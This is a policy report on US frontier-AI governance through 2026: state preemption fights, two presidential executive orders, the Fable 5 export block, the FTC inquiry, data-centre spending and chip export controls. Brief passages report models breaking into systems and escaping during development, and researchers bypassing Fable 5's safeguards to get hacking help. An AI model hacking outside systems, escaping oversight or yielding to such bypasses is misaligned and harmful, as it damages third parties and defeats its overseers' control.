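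The vote was a defeat for the industry, but a poor measure of concern about frontier AI. SB 53 was not yet law, and the moratorium's opponents mostly wanted to protect rules on child safety, deepfakes and musicians' voices. Many Republican governors and attorneys general also objected to losing power to the federal government. The frontier laws survived largely because the moratorium would have blocked so many other state laws.

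Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on courts, agencies and how much states fear losing the money.

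The FCC had already suggested in September that it might override state laws on its own authority. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), published a week after the order, Bonta's office announced that he and 23 other attorneys general had objected. SB 53 leaves room for compromise, because it allows the state to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

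The next proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use the models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

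The draft borrows heavily from SB 53, including the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. Its penalties are far higher, at up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The draft would therefore be stricter for developers of frontier models than the laws it would replace. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a maximum. His objection is strongest if AI keeps advancing quickly, because states would be unable to respond for three years. But if the alternative is no federal law, most of the country would have to rely on whatever three states can enforce, which weakens his objection.

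Senate negotiators were considering something stronger by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. Developers could challenge a block in court. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

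The Senate idea is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it would revive a power to keep dangerous models off the market. Leading senators of both parties were now discussing a national version of a duty that opponents had called unworkable in one state two years earlier. But at the end of September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

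### Campaign money and the midterms

The industry had prepared for these fights with campaign money. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of state laws, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its largest backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Carson founded a network called Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

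Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The group hardly mentioned AI in its advertisements. It attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, a subject more likely to sway Democratic voters in Manhattan. When a group opposes a candidate because of AI but campaigns on something else, the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI laws. The spending may affect legislators more than voters, because anyone thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knows they might be targeted too.

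AI was not a priority for most voters in 2026, so few are likely to have chosen a candidate because of it. Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the new Congress will have to reintroduce it.

California is already considering a more ambitious bill. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator want "speed limits" for AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill from Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for AI that improves itself, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. The laboratories would also have to file monthly safety reports, which independent experts would verify.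 The bill goes well beyond transparency by regulating how companies develop AI, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft would stop states from doing.

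## United States executive orders on AI, from Biden to Trump

Federal policy on frontier AI has come from presidents rather than Congress. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026, after an AI model proved alarmingly good at hacking, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release.

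An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers they already have by law. That makes it quick to issue, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

### The duty to report

Much of Biden's very long order dealt with privacy, discrimination, workers and the government's own use of AI. Its main requirement for frontier developers was to report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. These companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

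The duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's later threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the order targeted the next generation of models. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of its maximum speed, it would need about a month. The government would therefore know where anyone could train a reportable model quickly, even if the developer had not yet reported the model.

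The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industries important to defence. Critics thought Biden was stretching it to regulate a commercial technology. A separate part of the order used emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks. It would make American cloud companies keep records on foreign customers and report those who used their services to train large models, according to Biden's message to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives as *House Document 118-75*.

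The order did not let the government stop a model's release. A company whose model did badly in its tests had to report the results but could still release the model.

The order's mention of self-replication is fairly good evidence that the warnings of 2023 influenced it, because almost nobody outside AI safety was worried about self-replication. The rest of the order would probably have been much the same without those warnings.

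### What agencies finished and what survived

Agencies did most of the work required by Biden's order on time. In July 2024 the White House reported that they had completed every task due within the first 270 days. Commerce had started demanding reports from developers that January, and NIST had published guidance on the risks of generative AI. But two rules that would have formalized the reporting, one for developers and one for cloud companies, were still proposals when Biden left office. The developers' reports were confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they changed any decisions.

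Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he did so on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The repeal ended the reporting duty. Three days later, another order directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American AI dominance.

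NIST's guidance remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order, since revoking an order does not withdraw a finished document. The American testing institute also continued, under new names, and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, in almost the same words, so that threshold now helps determine which developers the state regulates.

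For the next year, the administration focused on speeding up AI. It published an AI Action Plan and the order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

### Mythos and the postponed signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this announcement was what alarmed Washington. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. When it planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone, including the government (*US to Evaluate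 Upcoming Models*).

Officials then considered several kinds of oversight. One plan would have had the Pentagon test AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change of approach. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

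By late May the White House had a draft order under which developers could volunteer their models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. He said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

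Press reports give other reasons for the postponement. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, phoned the president to object. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make the testing compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, though Musk denied having killed the order (The Jakarta Post, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, 2026). In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one person familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

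OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft order, while the heads of Meta and xAI, which were behind them in frontier AI, lobbied against it. The reason Trump gave in public was competition with China. He may well have been sincere, but this was also the most useful argument for companies that disliked the order for other reasons.

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the testing period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, which favoured the industry.

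### Capabilities, advocacy or incidents

The best-known incidents came after the signing, so they can't explain it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models.

Advocacy explains a little more. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to have the government test and approve powerful models. A day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release. By then officials had already spent weeks negotiating the draft, so the campaign did not start the order, though it may have helped to revive it.

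The abilities of Mythos are the best explanation. Officials began planning after Anthropic's announcement, and the testing scheme covers only hacking, the ability that had alarmed them. It leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which safety advocates had emphasised for years. The first evidence came from Anthropic, which has long warned about AI and had warned repeatedly about Mythos. But Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word. Earlier warnings may also have made officials quicker to take the news seriously, but this sequence of events can't show whether they did.

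### How the 2026 order works

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. They first had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

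The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release, but that release could come much later. Developers and the government choose the partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it.

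The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and other agencies to strengthen the government's defences. It ruled out using the testing scheme to create mandatory licensing. Anthropic called the order an important step, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

### The block on Fable 5

Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could block a model without using the executive order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

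Amazon researchers reportedly triggered the controls when they got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

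The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one as broad as this directive, which covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so some people suspected that the government had targeted the company for other reasons.

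OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Sam Altman told users this was "bad news". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, after the administration approved it. By early August, the government had also let Anthropic bring back its two models with stronger security.

These events make the word "voluntary" misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in practice set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A company can refuse to share a model, but it now knows how the government might respond. It is unclear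 whether that threat would work against a company with better political connections.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the rules for the testing scheme by its August deadline and met with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only participating companies may see the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

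The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. At that time, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether a participating company may also share a model with foreign governments. The second question matters for Britain because its institute depends on early access to American models.

There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, as Britain's institute does with some of its methods, but it is much less clear why the procedure has to be secret too. Outsiders can't tell whether the July incidents changed the framework, which was due within weeks of them.

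### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 30 October 2023 | 2 June 2026 |
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
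| In charge | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Publicity | Public thresholds and guidance, confidential reports | Classified tests, unpublished framework |
| Power to block a release | None | None in the order, but the government used export controls |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

Trump's order goes further than Biden's by providing for government access to models, which is more useful than a company's report because the government can run its own tests. But it covers a narrower range of dangers. A very large model that was good at helping to design a pathogen but poor at hacking would have been reportable under Biden's order and would fall outside Trump's.

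The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities would become targets.

### Proposals for reform

Some critics would keep the order and improve how it works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, so the government could start without a new law.

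The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the president's power to block AI models into law, with limits. A president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the decision, and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to override it. The group worries that, under the present secrecy, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

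Neither proposal would give the government much information about accidents during development. At a panel on the summer's escapes, an expert from LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. Biden's reporting requirement would have been a natural starting point for such rules, although it covered training plans and test results rather than escapes.

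### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act without a new executive order. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

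An old law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers, so the law could give some force to companies' voluntary safety promises. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This test is hard to apply to a model that escapes during development and harms another company. The FTC also has no general power to test models before release. Anthropic has nevertheless warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, which neither executive order required.

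## Capital spending and the giant data centres

Most governance measures adopted since 2023 call for developers to provide documents or access to their models. Over the same years, the largest technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres for training and running AI. This is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend the most. As of October 2026, their forecasts for the year totalled $720–740 billion, more than four times what they spent in 2023.

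### Spending by year

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | – | 28 | – | 162, with Oracle |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 118 | 72 | 416 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

Up to 2025, the table's figures cover property and equipment that the companies bought or acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review on a blog about cloud computing, and most of the earlier company figures are derived from its growth rates. The 2023 total comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) collected the October forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*, on the same blog. The 2022 total, from the infographic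 site Voronoi, includes Oracle, then a much smaller spender.

Published totals often disagree because companies define capital expenditure differently. In 2025, Amazon paid $131.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Adding finance leases gives $134.7 billion, while subtracting sales and incentives from the cash figure gives $128.3 billion. Microsoft's 2026 forecast fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion in July, although its plans hadn't changed. Microsoft (2026) had decided to assume that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15. This turns many future finance leases into operating leases, which Microsoft doesn't count as capital expenditure. The further cut to $170 billion in October did reflect lower expected spending, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

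The totals also overstate what goes into AI. Amazon's figure for 2025 includes about $38 billion for things like warehouses and trucks, and Epoch AI notes that the companies don't publish exactly how much they spend on AI. Higher prices account for some of the growth too. According to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*, Amazon blamed the cost of memory when it raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion.

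Capital spending began to rise across the big technology companies in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had increased its spending by 45%, but Amazon and Meta had spent less than in 2022. Late in 2024 Microsoft slowed its building and gave up gigawatts of planned leases, but it was soon expanding again. Epoch AI estimates that spending, including Oracle's, grew 72% a year from the middle of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months.

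In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's operating profit fell 37% (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the fall to legal settlements as well as AI. The companies have also made large commitments to future spending, with Alphabet alone having $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September.

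### The trend before ChatGPT

How much of this spending is new depends on the baseline. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) covers all American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. This investment reached 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, after a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. By this measure, about half of the investment is above the old norm, and most of the increase has come since the end of 2024.

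The four companies' capital spending, however, was already growing fast before ChatGPT. Voronoi puts their combined spending at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, a growth rate of about 32% a year. At that rate they would have spent about $373 billion in 2025 and $491 billion in 2026. Their actual spending in 2025 was only 12% above this trend, but the forecast for 2026 is nearly 50% above it, which means about a third of the forecast spending is above the earlier trend.

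The lower estimate is probably too low. Part of the growth before 2020 came from businesses moving their work from their own computers to the cloud, which raised these four companies' spending without raising the national total. That shift could not have kept up the same pace forever, and spending had already fallen well below the line by 2023. But attributing the whole $720–740 billion to the AI boom overcounts its effect by several hundred billion dollars.

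### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after he took office. The partners were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. They said they would put $500 billion into American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.

In practice, Stargate has been more a name for data centres that other companies build and OpenAI uses than a single fund. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describe this arrangement at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where Oracle leases the campus and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to raise the construction money itself, but the companies that do are betting on its future revenue.

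The campus in Abilene, Texas, is the furthest along. Part of it has been running since September 2025, and it is the leading project in the $89.5 billion of data-centre construction under way in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. At Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, construction was well advanced by October 2026. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the site got its permit for 620 gas engines in November. An earlier permit had covered less than half the power it needed.

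Project Jupiter, the largest Stargate site, is supposed to use 2.45 gigawatts (GW), about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. It may open a year or two late because of trouble getting gas to its fuel cells, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by ServerNews in July 2026. OpenAI has kept adding sites anyway. It announced a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia in July (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company in August (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

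The sums in these announcements are hard to compare. Project Jupiter's price is $165 billion, or $67 billion per gigawatt, while the Georgia campus costs $30 billion, or about $9 billion per gigawatt, probably because the Georgia figure leaves out most of the chips. The $500 billion for Stargate as a whole is best read as a target. According to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which draws on the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, its backers still had to show eighteen months after the announcement that they could turn it into working infrastructure.

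Meta pays for its Hyperion data centres in Louisiana in a similar way. A separate company, 20% owned by Meta, owns the $27 billion project. Meta will rent the buildings from 2029 and has guaranteed the other investors a return if it doesn't renew the lease. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capital expenditure, so the table above understates Meta's commitments. Stargate differs mainly in its tenant, OpenAI, which has to grow very quickly to pay for the sites it has reserved. Meta's existing business brought in $116 billion of cash in 2025, before capital spending.

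### From money to computing power

Roughly two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment. Alphabet spent 65% of its technical investment on servers and networks in the third quarter of 2026 and the rest on data centres. Microsoft's split is about the same.

Epoch AI projects that Project Jupiter will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site could do about 5 × 10²¹ per second. That is 50 times the threshold at which Biden's executive order required owners to report a computing cluster. At 40% of its maximum speed, the site would take under three hours to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, and about 14 hours to pass California's threshold of 10²⁶. These times only illustrate the site's size, because splitting one training run across millions of chips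 is very difficult.

More computing power speeds up AI research because developers are short of it. With more, they can train larger models or give them more practice in reinforcement learning. They can also try more ideas at once, since experiments compete for the same chips, and run more of the AI agents that now do part of the research. In the filing for its stock market listing, which Klein quotes, Anthropic gives limits on available computing power as a reason for developing its own data centres.

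But larger training runs bring diminishing returns, so doubling spending doesn't double the pace of AI progress. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the loss by only about 11%. A small drop in loss can still bring a large gain in useful abilities, though it is hard to predict which ones.

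Much of the new capacity also serves customers rather than research. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI companies. Meta told investors that Muse, its personal agent, takes a lot of computing power to run. This use helps progress indirectly, because revenue from today's products pays for the next models. Better engineering can also substitute for spending. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft got four times as much work out of the systems that run its Copilot assistant.

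The spending also takes time to have an effect. A chip installed in a finished building may be running within weeks, but Project Jupiter will not reach its projected size until late 2028 at the earliest. Part of the record spending of 2026 will therefore contribute to models released two or more years later.

### Why the companies say they are spending

Executives most often explain the spending by saying that customers want more capacity than their companies can supply. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July 2026 that demand had exceeded supply for several quarters, and that the company quickly sold any capacity it freed up. Microsoft's cloud business was still growing fast in the autumn, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). The cloud businesses of Amazon and Google also had large backlogs of signed contracts in late 2025, worth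 $200 billion and $155 billion respectively (S&P Global, 2025).

Some of this demand comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. Microsoft's contracted future revenue rose 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but excluding OpenAI it rose 25%. The total a year earlier was about $368 billion, so other customers added at most 25% of that, or $92 billion, and OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the $310 billion increase. Present sales come from a wide range of customers, but much of the expected growth depends on OpenAI's plans succeeding.

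Executives also talk about an opportunity they could miss. In October 2025, when Alphabet raised its spending forecast for that year from $85 billion to $91–93 billion, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a "massive opportunity ahead" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and expected to spend meaningfully more in 2027. Executives also worry about falling behind. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than that of investing too much. If each company reasons this way, all of them will spend more than they would without rivals.

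Belief in very powerful AI is most visible at Meta. Presenting its results in October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was moving towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Unlike the other three companies, Meta has no large cloud business, so customer demand explains its spending less well. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in the October statements from Amazon and Alphabet. This is weak evidence about what their executives believe, because people who expect AGI would still talk to shareholders about paying customers. But it does suggest that the companies can justify most of the spending to investors without mentioning AGI.

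The executives know they could be overbuilding. When an analyst asked Microsoft about this in July, Nadella said that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. Hood answered that most of the money goes on chips, which the company orders at relatively short notice, so it could slow its spending if demand weakened.

### Government help and local opposition

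Governments have helped mainly by letting companies build quickly. Days before leaving office in January 2025, Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to offer land for AI data centres. In July 2025, on the day he published his AI Action Plan, Donald Trump replaced that order with one that speeds up environmental permits and opens federal sites to developers. In New Mexico, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion in bonds for Project Jupiter. The bonds serve mainly to exempt the project from property tax and do not commit the county's own money.

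Companies need official help most with electricity. Many can't wait for a connection to the grid, so they build gas plants on site, which require air-pollution permits. Texas stopped approving these permits for two months in autumn 2026. When it started again in November, it approved about 5 GW of gas plants within a week.

The public has turned against data centres over the same period. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Pew Research Center found that the share who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% by the summer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* includes both findings and lists projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or cancelled.

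OpenAI offered commitments to residents near its Georgia site and considered calling its data centres "compute campuses" (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*). The Project Jupiter data centre has met protests and lawsuits, and Oracle has promised 2 GW of renewable energy for New Mexico, but the data centre itself will still run on gas (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*).

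So far, opposition has stopped individual projects but has not slowed the national build-out much. AIAIAI.FYI's hand-checked list had eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects in November, while Epoch AI was tracking 96 very large sites, 76 of them already operating. Late deliveries and gas shortages seem to have caused at least as much delay as protests.

Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised to pause all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards. Her reasons have little to do with the risks of advanced AI, but a long pause in Texas could slow AI development more than any of the transparency laws. The pause would come late, however, because data centres in the state already have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power.

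## Export controls on AI chips

Most of the new data centres run on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best of these chips. Under an export control, the seller usually has to apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

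### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) summarises the first broad rules, dated 7 October. They required licences for advanced AI chips, for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment and parts going to China's more advanced chip factories. A factory counted as advanced if it made processors at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and consider those for foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help an advanced factory of either kind, even if they exported nothing.

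The rules also cover some foreign products that depend on American technology, which is how Washington can restrict chips from Taiwan. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a sequence in which the United States first blocked the chips, then the software and machines China would need to make its own, then the components it would need to build those machines. Some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the United States also needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

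### The people behind the rules

The surge of attention came too late to cause these rules, because planning was well advanced by September 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that Commerce had already told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China, a restriction that became public on 1 September. Two weeks later the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He wanted as large a lead as possible in advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

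But earlier attention among specialists may have mattered. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, traces the key work to people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also became White House advisers. CSET's funders included Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

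These careers are only weak evidence of why the officials acted. The stated reasons for the rules were China's military, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens. The United States had been in a trade war with China since 2018 and had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, so some further controls were likely even if nobody in the White House had thought about AGI. The specialists more plausibly influenced the choice to target the data-centre chips used to train AI. Few politicians had heard of these chips in 2022, but people who expected powerful AI already thought computing power would determine who built it.

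According to Transformer, senior officials became more worried about AGI, and about a rival getting it first, after ChatGPT's release. The surge could therefore have influenced the later rounds of controls, although the first of these also had a simpler cause in Nvidia's workaround to the rules.

### How the thresholds work

The 2022 rules scored a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Exporting a chip required a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

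Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. One of them, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold, but was legal to export because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second.

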